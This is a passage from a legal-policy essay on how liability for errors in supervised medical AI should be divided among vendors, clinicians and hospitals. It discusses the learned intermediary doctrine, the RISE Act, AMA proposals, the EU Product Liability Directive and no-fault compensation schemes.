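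Judges often quote Judge Wisdom's rationale in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). He reasoned that prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and that the doctor can consider both the drug's tendencies and the patient's susceptibilities. The doctor therefore makes a judgment "bottomed on a knowledge of both the patient and the palliative" (quoted in FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*).

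Wyeth, the drug maker, nevertheless lost that case. A public health nurse had given its polio vaccine to a child, Anita Reyes, and no doctor had weighed the risks for her. The court reasoned that the justification for the doctrine disappears when no physician makes an individual judgment. It followed Judge Merrill's earlier decision in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, in which a pharmacist had given the vaccine to a healthy 39-year-old man at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in 1963. Within 30 days the man showed signs of paralysis, and he never regained the use of his legs.

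The nurse and the pharmacist were both health professionals who dealt with the patient in person, but their involvement did not protect Wyeth because nobody had decided whether that particular patient should have the vaccine. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's mark would count as an intermediary. A doctor who approves a long list of "normal" results at once would be more like the nurse in *Reyes*, and there would be no intermediary when software clears a scan that no radiologist opens.

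The law firm Crowell & Moring, which advises vendors, warned that the maker of software that picks out normal images "not needing physician review" could lose the learned intermediary defence. It advised vendors to make clear in warnings, instructions and marketing that a physician should review every AI decision. A vendor can follow that advice by adding a sentence to the manual, whether or not the radiologists who buy the tool have time to review every decision.

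Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may still protect developers from failure-to-warn claims when the AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a health record. They argue that this protection loses its basis when a chatbot advises patients directly. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) goes further and suggests that AI could strengthen the doctrine, since it may help doctors understand drugs better. That would give drug makers more reason to rely on doctors, but it wouldn't excuse software vendors from responsibility for their own errors.

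Warnings about AI are also less useful to a doctor than warnings about drugs. If a drug maker warns that a pill is dangerous for people with kidney disease, the doctor can test the patient's kidneys. If a vendor warns that its tool misses one cancer in ten, the radiologist still can't tell whether it missed one in a particular scan. A warning that the tool misses more cancers in dense breasts is more helpful, because the radiologist can see which breasts are dense. So the doctrine works fairly well for known weaknesses in recognizable groups of patients, but badly for unpredictable errors.

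The doctrine may not excuse a vendor from warning the health system either. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, even though it had warned the surgeons. Hospitals also buy most medical AI, and they often choose its settings and decide how many cases each clinician reviews. A vendor that knows its tool becomes unsafe when radiologists hurry has good reason to tell the hospital, because an individual radiologist may be unable to slow down.

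Most US courts decide design claims, which the doctrine does not cover, by weighing a product's risks against its benefits. Duffourc and Gerke list the factors they would consider for medical AI: its usefulness, the probability of danger, whether the maker could have avoided the danger, the state of the art, and how removing the danger would affect the product's cost or usefulness. Supervision could count here, because a reliable check makes harm less likely. The vendor would then get credit for supervision in proportion to how well it works. That seems fairer than treating a doctor's presence as a complete defense, but it gives vendors less predictability, which is much of what they want.

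### When nobody can explain the output

Sometimes neither the clinician nor the vendor can explain why the software gave a particular answer. Duffourc and Gerke argue that this makes it hard or impossible for users to recognize and correct its errors. They cite a system that learned from medical records to sort pneumonia patients by risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because such patients had done well in the past. Those patients had done well because doctors knew about the asthma and gave them more intensive care. A doctor would reject the system's advice after seeing that it counted asthma as a good sign, but might send the patient home after seeing only the words "low risk".

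Defenders of a liability limit can reasonably reply that doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and Schweikart records the argument that human reasoning is partly a black box too. A clinician who can check the software's answer another way does not need to know how the software reached it. A radiologist can look at the mammogram, and an emergency doctor can partly check a sepsis alarm by examining the patient. A prediction that a woman has a 4% chance of developing cancer within five years is much harder to check, because there is nothing yet to find.

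Federal law already contains a similar test. Duffourc and Gerke note that diagnostic software is likely to count as a medical device when the health care provider cannot "independently review the basis" for its output. A legislature could borrow that test and limit liability only for software whose output a clinician can check. It would also have to consider whether the clinician's workplace allows the check. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls the learned intermediary doctrine a strained analogy when meaningful oversight depends on technical and organizational arrangements outside the clinician's control.

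An inexplicable output also weakens the claim that the clinician knows more than the vendor. Both may be equally ignorant about that one case, but the vendor usually knows more over many cases because it can compare thousands of outputs with patients' later outcomes and find the groups for whom the tool does badly. A single radiologist who sees a few of the tool's errors a year can't identify those groups.

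### The RISE Act

Lummis's bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, is the most direct proposal to base legal immunity on professional supervision. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must be an individual with specialized training and a licence, who owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A radiologist would normally qualify, but a hospital or a patient who consults a chatbot at home would not.

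Courts could read the words about independent judgment in two ways. If the radiologist approved the woman's scan in three seconds because the software had marked it normal, the woman could argue that the radiologist exercised no independent judgment, so the vendor has no immunity. The vendor would reply that the phrase describes how the profession works in general. If courts agreed with her, vendors would lose immunity whenever supervision had failed, much as in *Reyes*. If they agreed with the vendor, almost any licensed user would be enough to give the vendor immunity.

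To qualify for the immunity, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before it releases the product, and keep both current. The model card covers the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies the redactions in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failure modes. Much of this is better suited to chatbots than to mammogram software, which may not use prompts.

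The bill sets no minimum for performance. A vendor whose tool misses a third of cancers could qualify for immunity if it published that figure and did not act recklessly. The immunity covers ordinary carelessness, but not recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The woman in the mammogram example could not recover damages from a vendor that carelessly trained its tool on too few women with dense breasts and disclosed the weakness, though she could if the vendor had lied about it.

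A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. Under the text, a developer that misses the deadline loses the shield only if the delay also causes the injury. VentureBeat (2025) reported the rule without this second condition. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its tool overlooks a certain type of tumour, and tells nobody. If the tool misreads a woman's scan on March 20, she would probably have no claim, since the deadline has not passed. If it misreads her scan on April 10 instead, she would have to show that a timely update would have changed what her radiologist did.

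Lummis presents the bill as keeping responsibility with professionals, but it does not make them liable for anything new. A radiologist who misses a tumour despite being careful already owes the patient nothing, and under the bill the vendor would owe nothing either. So in some cases the bill would move the loss from the vendor to the patient.

The best-known early criticism concerned secrecy more than patients. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had advised Lummis's office on the draft, "tentatively" endorsed the bill. But he was concerned that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, that thirty days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much in the name of intellectual property.

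The American Medical Association has since asked for nearly the opposite. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended when it injures a patient. It wants vendors to be responsible, along with any health system that requires doctors to use the tool. It also questions whether doctors can verify as much as Lummis assumes. For instance, an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to check what data it used. If a legislature gave both vendors and physicians the protection they want, a patient might have nobody left to sue except the health system.

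PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists the RISE Act in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it went on the day Lummis introduced it. Its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, passed a year ago. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, although Lummis's colleagues could reintroduce it.

### Proposals in 2026

The main federal proposals of 2026 have not taken up the idea of immunity in exchange for disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Overriding those laws need not block ordinary injury claims, which rest on older law that applies to everyone. The law firm Baker Donelson points out that another proposal, the Trump America AI Act, explicitly "shall not preempt any generally applicable law", including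 judge-made common law. A patient's negligence claim would probably survive that act. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft meant to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The boldest state proposal would remove the supervising clinician. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, published a new version of its model bill in September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Under the bill, states would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. A licensed company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on its treatment, which normally brings a duty of care. HeartWise avoided liability partly because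 it was not a health care provider, and a company licensed under the Cicero bill could hardly argue that. In this respect the proposal is more consistent than the RISE Act, because a company that makes the doctor's decisions would also have the doctor's relationship with the patient.

### Three versions of the limit

A legislature that accepts the general argument still has to decide how much to limit vendor liability. It could give vendors full immunity, make immunity conditional on disclosure and proven performance, or reduce the vendor's share of damages. These options depend on very different assumptions about the supervising clinician.

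Full immunity would protect the vendor whenever a professional used its tool. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in a year that would each seriously harm someone if uncorrected, and radiologists correct 80 of them. A court might find that the radiologist was careless in eight of the remaining 20. The other twelve patients could not recover damages from either the radiologist or the vendor, even if the vendor had built the tool badly. Full immunity would be fair to patients only if clinicians caught nearly every serious error and were at fault for most of the few they missed. In practice, these conditions conflict, because the harder an error is to see, the less likely a court is to blame the clinician for missing it. Patients would therefore go uncompensated most often for the errors that only the vendor could have prevented.

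Conditional immunity depends less on the clinician if the conditions are good. Disclosure alone, as in the RISE Act, helps only if clinicians read the documents, understand them and can act on them while reading a scan. A legislature could partly make up for this by also requiring a vendor to show that radiologists using its tool miss fewer cancers than radiologists working without it. The clinician would not need to catch most of the software's errors, provided that the two together did better than the clinician alone. Patients as a group would benefit, but a patient whose cancer was missed would still get no compensation from the vendor.

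The proof would have to come from conditions like those in which hospitals use the tool. If radiologists in the trial had five minutes for each scan and radiologists in the clinic have one, the result may not carry over. Somebody would therefore have to keep measuring the tool's performance after the sale. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Vendors might reasonably accept monitoring in exchange for immunity, but it would make the immunity less valuable to them.

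Reducing the vendor's share of damages is the easiest limit to justify. It requires only that the clinician prevent some harm that the vendor could not have prevented as easily, which is plausible for most supervised tools. Many states already let juries divide fault in each case, so a vendor with a well-supervised product may pay less without any new statute. A fixed reduction would make the vendor's costs easier to predict and insure. It would also be crude, because it would give the same discount to a vendor whose software writes a draft for a hurried doctor to sign and to one whose software shows its output only after the doctor has read the scan.

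A statute that limits vendor liability would have to specify who bears the share the vendor no longer owes. If a jury assigns $400,000 of a loss to the vendor and the law halves that, someone else has to bear the other $200,000. If the law shifts it to the radiologist, malpractice premiums will rise and the AMA will object. If the law makes no one else liable for it, the patient bears that part of the loss.

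## The case for holding the vendor liable despite supervision

Supporters of vendor liability point to decisions the vendor made long before the radiologist opened the woman's scan. The vendor picked the training images, set the score at which the tool raises an alarm, designed the screen that shows "normal", and told clinics how well the tool works. The radiologist can disagree with the tool's result for one patient but cannot change how the tool analyzes the next patient's scan.

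### What the vendor can fix

One repair by the vendor can replace a lot of checking by radiologists. Suppose 300 clinics each use a tool on 10,000 mammograms a year, and across all of them it misses a certain kind of tumour in 600 women a year. The average clinic would have two such cases, probably read by different radiologists, and might not learn of them until the next screening. A vendor that collected results from every clinic could look for the pattern in all 600. Radiologists might catch the same tumours by spending 30 more seconds on each scan, but that would take 25,000 hours a year across three million scans. Retraining the tool once would probably cost less, and would also protect patients whose radiologist is tired.

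The vendor will have those 600 examples only if clinics send it their patients' later diagnoses, which takes staff time. But a vendor that expects to pay damages for missed tumours has a good reason to ask for the data, and perhaps to lower its price for clinics that provide it. A vendor with immunity has less reason to look for weaknesses, especially if it must publish whatever it finds.

The vendor's sales claims also matter. Some tools are sold mainly to save time, and a clinic would save no time if its radiologists examined each scan as slowly as before. A vendor that advertises faster reading should therefore expect radiologists to check less. This argument is weaker for a tool sold as an extra safeguard, like the one in Aberdeen, which added to the readers' work.

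American courts dealt with a similar problem in factories. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), a punch press with no guard crushed the hand of the young man operating it. The press's maker argued that factory owners customarily added the safety devices. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a jury could still find the maker liable, because leaving the guard to the buyer meant that some presses would run without one. The court also refused to let the maker use the worker's carelessness as a defense, since a guard exists to protect people who are careless for a moment.

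A patient could argue that a radiologist's lapse of attention is just as foreseeable as a press operator's, and that a vendor should design for it. The comparison is imperfect because a guard stops the ram whoever is working the press, while no known change to a detection tool would make it find every cancer. The patient would still have to identify a change the vendor could reasonably have made, such as a lower threshold for dense breasts. If she can, the radiologist's inattention looks like a poor excuse for the vendor's failure to make it.

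The case for vendor liability is strongest when the clinician cannot see what went into the output. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts worry that triage systems might misjudge how sick a patient is from medical history, vital signs and imaging without the attending doctor knowing. Suppose such a system ranks a man with a heart attack as a low priority and he waits three hours. Even a very competent doctor has no chance to correct the ranking before seeing him. A radiologist is better placed to catch an error because the mammogram is on the screen.

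### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the worry that a human supervisor will take the blame for a machine's failure. Elish compared such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its maker at the expense of a human operator who had little control over what the system did.

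One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Much of the public explanation afterwards centred on operator error. The operators did make a serious mistake, but the control panel did not show them whether the valve was actually closed.

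Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, which they had rarely practised. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning made things worse because it went silent when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to treat as valid, then sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish argues that automation had taken over most of the flying, which eroded the skill the pilots needed when it stopped.

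Similarly, a radiologist who has agreed with a tool ten thousand times must notice the one scan it gets wrong, and the radiologist's name is on the report.

But Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the press and investigators explained them, which can't show how often courts blame the wrong party. Public blame and legal liability can also fall on different parties. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

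Elish's argument also depends on the human having had little control, which is a question of fact. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the tool's answer has a lot of control, and it would be fair to blame them for a careless reading. The moral crumple zone is therefore a good reason to distrust a rule that automatically makes the clinician responsible, but a patient who wants the vendor to pay still has to prove that the vendor was at fault.

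### The American Medical Association's plan

The AMA, the largest US physicians' group, has made a similar argument for years. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then its president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the developer, the vendor or the organization that bought the algorithm is often best placed to answer for its output.

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a fuller framework, the issue brief that divides responsibility among physicians, vendors and health systems. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the AMA's earlier guidance about how organizations should govern clinical AI. Vaidya reports the AMA's reasoning that physicians do not control much of how AI is built and deployed, so they should not have to serve as the safeguard between the system and the patient. In the mammogram example,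 this division would probably make the vendor responsible for a badly chosen threshold, the clinic for installing the tool without testing it, and the radiologist for a careless reading.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Any proposal to hold vendors liable has to address these clauses because they can make clinics pay instead. Suppose a court orders a vendor to pay $400,000 for a defective tool, but the clinic had agreed to reimburse the vendor for any claim. The patient gets her money, but the clinic pays for a defect it could not repair. The vendor then has little financial reason to repair the tool unless clinics demand a lower price or leave.

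The AMA's November policy goes further and asks for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. Bettelheim reports that in such cases the AMA wants an injured patient's claim to go to the manufacturer or vendor instead of becoming a malpractice suit. It also wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Without insurance, a young company could lose a $2 million case and be unable to pay.

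The AMA's policy also says that a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible if the product's errors harm someone. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an earlier request for "clearly aligned liability and incentives" where use is mandatory. The request is reasonable because a radiologist who may not switch the tool off cannot avoid its risks. However, a hospital that makes its radiologists use a tool that finds more cancers would have to pay for the tool's errors, while one that calls the same tool optional might not. Hospitals could respond by making tools optional on paper and expecting everyone to use them.

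The words "as intended" will probably cause the most trouble. Most medical AI comes with instructions that the clinician check the output. If a radiologist approves the woman's scan in three seconds, the vendor can argue that this was not the intended use, and the radiologist would lose the protection. Because the vendor writes the instructions, it could also demand more checking than almost any radiologist has time for, and few physicians would then qualify. If courts instead protected any physician who used the tool for the right kind of patient, physicians would have less to lose by approving scans without looking. The RISE Act's phrase "independent professional judgment" has nearly the same problem, but its ambiguity determines whether the vendor escapes liability.

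The AMA has an interest in the outcome because its members are doctors, who would face fewer lawsuits and probably pay less for insurance if vendors were held liable. In 2025 it told the federal government that liability for AI was still, in the words of one of its position papers, "a top issue for physicians". It has also resisted new duties for physicians. It submitted comments opposing the federal health department's proposed rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. The final rule makes the fairly modest demand that physicians make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm.

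The AMA's other positions tend to support holding physicians responsible. In June 2026 it adopted a policy meant to ensure that decision-support tools give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". In November it distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine in a release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*. At an AMA panel in 2025, one speaker said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. Senator Lummis's office also uses the phrase "ultimately responsible" to explain why vendors should be immune. If physicians want to keep the final say because their judgment protects patients, it is hard to see why they should not be held responsible when they use that judgment carelessly.

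These positions could be reconciled by holding physicians liable for errors a competent colleague would have noticed, and vendors liable for errors nobody in the clinic could have seen. Much of the October framework appears to fit that division. The November request fits it only if "as intended" includes reasonable care. In that case the protection adds little, because a careful physician is not negligent anyway, though it might still spare careful doctors a trial. Doctors also have some reason to worry about being blamed whichever way they decide. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), Bettelheim reported that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

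Hospitals and device makers have so far argued mostly about monitoring, and neither group answers the AMA's point about who should pay for errors. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform, and say that many are "black boxes" in which a hospital would struggle to find flaws. That supports the AMA's view of vendors, but hospitals are unlikely to welcome paying for errors in tools they require clinicians to use. AdvaMed opposes monitoring that ignores a product's risk and wants the FDA to keep its current way of evaluating devices that use generative AI. It raises a fair question about the cost of monitoring, since collecting later diagnoses from 300 clinics may be worthwhile for a cancer tool but excessive for software that measures bone length.

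### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union has written much of the case for vendor liability into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive generally still covers a tool that a clinic installed earlier, although the new one may apply if the tool is later substantially modified.

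The directive treats software, including AI software, as a product, whether it comes inside a scanner or through a browser, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took all reasonable care. After the sale, it remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the software is under its control.

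The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
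- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes.
- If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely.

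The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions.

Article 13 covers the case of a supervising clinician, though it doesn't mention doctors. If a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the damage, the third party's part in it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The 1985 directive had the same rule, but the rule now clearly covers software, and a common reason for having a clinician supervise software is to catch its errors.

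Suppose the woman in the mammogram example lives in Munich, and the tool reached the market in 2027. Its vendor had set the threshold too high for women with dense breasts, and the radiologist carelessly approved the scan. Her losses are €500,000. She asks the court to make the vendor disclose the tool's results by breast density, which show that it missed far more cancers in women like her than comparable tools did. The court finds a defect. The vendor replies that any competent radiologist would have seen the shadow. Even if so, the vendor owes her the full €500,000 and can then try to recover part of it from the radiologist or the clinic.

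Supervision might still help the vendor earlier in the case, when the court decides whether the tool is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a tool to find every cancer when a radiologist will also read the scan. The woman would answer that radiologists predictably rely on the tool, and that the court must take this into account when judging its safety. If the court accepted the vendor's argument, there would be no defect, and Article 13, which stops a clinician's mistake from reducing the vendor's liability, would never apply.

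Vendors can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit this defence. Some may argue that a wrong reading is only bad information. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a woman who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. This defence looks weak for diagnostic software, since the new directive expressly covers software and the fault would lie in how the software works. The question would be harder for a chatbot that repeats a bad health tip.

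The Product Liability Directive does not cover claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent, which remain a matter for national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. The withdrawal has limited effect on supervised medical AI because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which a person caused the harm after taking the AI's advice into account, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to a human decision in the ordinary way. The radiologist fits that description fairly well. The drafters had accepted much of the argument for treating the clinician as the responsible party, which makes it more striking that the Product Liability Directive does not reduce vendors'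 liability on that basis.

### American bills and laws

The United States has no equivalent of Article 13 for AI. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are coming to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. That overstates the change in clinical AI, where HeartWise defeated the negligence claim and the suits over TruDi have not produced a judgment against a vendor.

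Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A hospital could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

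The AI LEAD Act might help patients most by giving them a federal claim, an effect its sponsors did not emphasize. Preemption displaces only state claims, so a patient whose state claim fails under *Riegel* could arguably still sue under the Act. Device makers would certainly contest this, and a court might decide that Congress did not mean to reopen cases about devices that the FDA has already approved.

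The SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal that is still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It targets the most advanced general models, so it would matter more for an AI agent that renews prescriptions than for a mammogram tool.

A narrow California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to radiologists who use the system as well as to vendors. It leaves other defences alone and expressly lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was also at fault. A vendor can therefore still blame the doctor who was supposed to check the software, which is the defence vendors need for supervised medical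 AI.

### Would the vendor pay for the doctor's carelessness?

The main objection to vendor liability is that a vendor could end up paying because a radiologist didn't bother to look. The usual legal remedy is a contribution claim, in which a defendant who has paid more than its share recovers the excess from another liable defendant.

In the example of the woman's $1 million loss, the radiologist is 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. In a state that lets her collect everything from either of them, she might collect the full $1 million from the vendor. The vendor can then claim $600,000 from the radiologist, whose insurer would probably pay, leaving the vendor to bear only its own $400,000 share. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the vendor would pay just $400,000 from the start.

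A vendor held liable for its tool's errors can seek contribution from a radiologist only if the radiologist was at fault. Suppose a tool's errors would seriously harm 100 patients a year if nobody caught them, and radiologists catch 80, carelessly miss eight and miss the other twelve despite taking reasonable care. If each injured patient can prove a defect, the vendor could seek contribution for the eight but would have to pay in full for the twelve. It would not be paying for anyone else's carelessness in those twelve cases, because the radiologists did nothing wrong.

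In practice, contribution often fails to leave each defendant paying its own share. If the radiologist has too little insurance or none, the vendor may have to cover the shortfall. Supporters of vendor liability would rather that loss fall on a company with a defective product than on a patient who did nothing wrong. If the radiologist settles early for $200,000, many states bar the vendor from claiming contribution afterwards. Some then subtract the $200,000 from what the woman can collect, which leaves the vendor owing $800,000. Others subtract the radiologist's 60% share, so the vendor owes $400,000 and the woman loses the difference between that share and the settlement.

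Contribution also takes time and money. According to Medical Brief, Harvard Law School professor Glenn Cohen has said that defendants "may point to one another as the party at fault", and may have contracts that shift the liability elsewhere. A vendor may also hesitate to sue radiologists who use its product, because their hospital could switch to a competitor. It might instead bear the cost and raise its prices, so that careful clinics help pay for the mistakes of careless ones. The vendor could limit this by charging more to clinics with poor records, if it can identify them.

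The objection would be much stronger if legislators also shielded physicians from liability, as the AMA might want. In most states a defendant can get contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient. If a statute barred the patient's claim against the radiologist, the vendor generally could not recover the $600,000 from anyone. In states where one defendant can owe the whole loss, the vendor would then pay for the radiologist's carelessness, as vendors fear. A legislature that wants vendors to answer for their defects should therefore be wary of protecting careless physicians in the same bill.

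## The case for shared liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault compensation

Being able to sue both the radiologist and the vendor does not help a patient who cannot prove that either was at fault. In the earlier example of a tool with 100 dangerous errors a year, radiologists missed twelve of them despite taking reasonable care. If those twelve patients cannot identify a defect in the tool, neither the radiologists nor the vendor owes them compensation.

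Sometimes neither party is at fault, because each reasonably relied on the other. Suppose the vendor set its threshold fairly high to spare healthy women false alarms, knowing that a radiologist would read every scan. The radiologist, like most colleagues, spent a little less time on scans marked "normal" because the mark was usually right. A jury might well find both choices reasonable, even though together they caused the woman's tumour to be missed.

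In other cases somebody may have been at fault, but the patient cannot show who. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation, and the surgeon had to finish without it. The patient sued the robot's maker over his lasting injuries. The court excluded testimony from his expert, a doctor experienced in robotic surgery, because the doctor lacked technical knowledge of the machine, and the maker won without a trial. The robot did not use AI, but the lawyer Benny Chan cites the case in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), which argues that AI fits traditional liability rules badly because it is complex, opaque and hard to predict.

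### A common enterprise

Benny Chan, writing in the *American Journal of Law & Medicine*, proposes treating the physician, the hospital and the system's manufacturer as a common enterprise, so that the patient can hold them liable together. Liability would be strict, so the patient would not have to prove that any of them was careless. David Vladeck, a law professor, suggested a similar approach for driverless cars in 2014.

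The woman in the mammogram example would have to show that the clinic used the tool on her scan, that the reading was wrong, and that the delay harmed her. She would not need to find out whether the threshold or the radiologist's haste mattered more. If the members were jointly liable, she could collect the whole sum from any of them.

The parties sharing liability could agree on their shares in the purchase contract, or a court could divide the cost by fault if there is evidence of who was at fault, and equally if there isn't. Contracts would be cheaper, but a legislature might want to set a minimum share for each party so that vendors could not use indemnification clauses to shift nearly all the cost to clinics.

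Benny Chan expects strict liability to give all the members strong incentives to take care. They already deal with each other and could agree to exchange data on missed cancers. However, a member that bears only part of a loss saves only that part by preventing it. If retraining the tool costs $500,000 and would prevent $800,000 of injuries, a vendor that bears half the loss would save only $400,000, so it has no financial reason to retrain the tool unless the clinics help to pay.

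The proposal might also discourage clinics from buying good tools. Suppose a group of clinics without AI misses 100 cancers a year, 20 of them negligently. It owes damages for those 20. If it buys a tool that halves its misses, strict liability would make the clinics and their vendor pay for all 50 that remain. A legislature could avoid this disincentive by making clinics strictly liable for missed diagnoses with or without AI, but that would be a far larger change to malpractice law.

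Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of Medtech*, considers common enterprise liability for systems that are opaque or keep adapting. The case for shared liability is probably strongest for these systems. If a sepsis alarm adapts to one hospital's patients and then misses a case, both the vendor's design and the hospital's data shaped the version that failed, and it may be impossible to tell which was to blame.

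### The US vaccine fund

Under no-fault compensation, a fund pays the patient without proof that anyone was negligent or any product defective. Congress set up such a fund for vaccines in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Senator Lummis gives a similar reason for protecting AI developers, but the vaccine law gave patients a new way to get compensation in return for protecting manufacturers.

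The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a shot against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. An injured person files a petition against the federal government, and an official called a special master decides it. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If her injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise, she has to show causation with a medical theory, a logical sequence of events and plausible timing. Either way, she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

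She can recover medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that administers the programme. The fund also pays her lawyer, usually even if she loses.

A patient must go through the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program before suing a vaccine manufacturer for more than $1,000. She can then accept the award and give up her claim, or refuse it and sue, although the law bars some claims even then. She can also leave the programme if it hasn't reached a decision after 240 days. Some observers worry about how often this happens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, and one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions.

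Congress wanted decisions within those 240 days, but they take two to three years on average, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and the statute allows only eight special masters to decide them. By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions, about half of which led to payment, and had spent about $5.6 billion.

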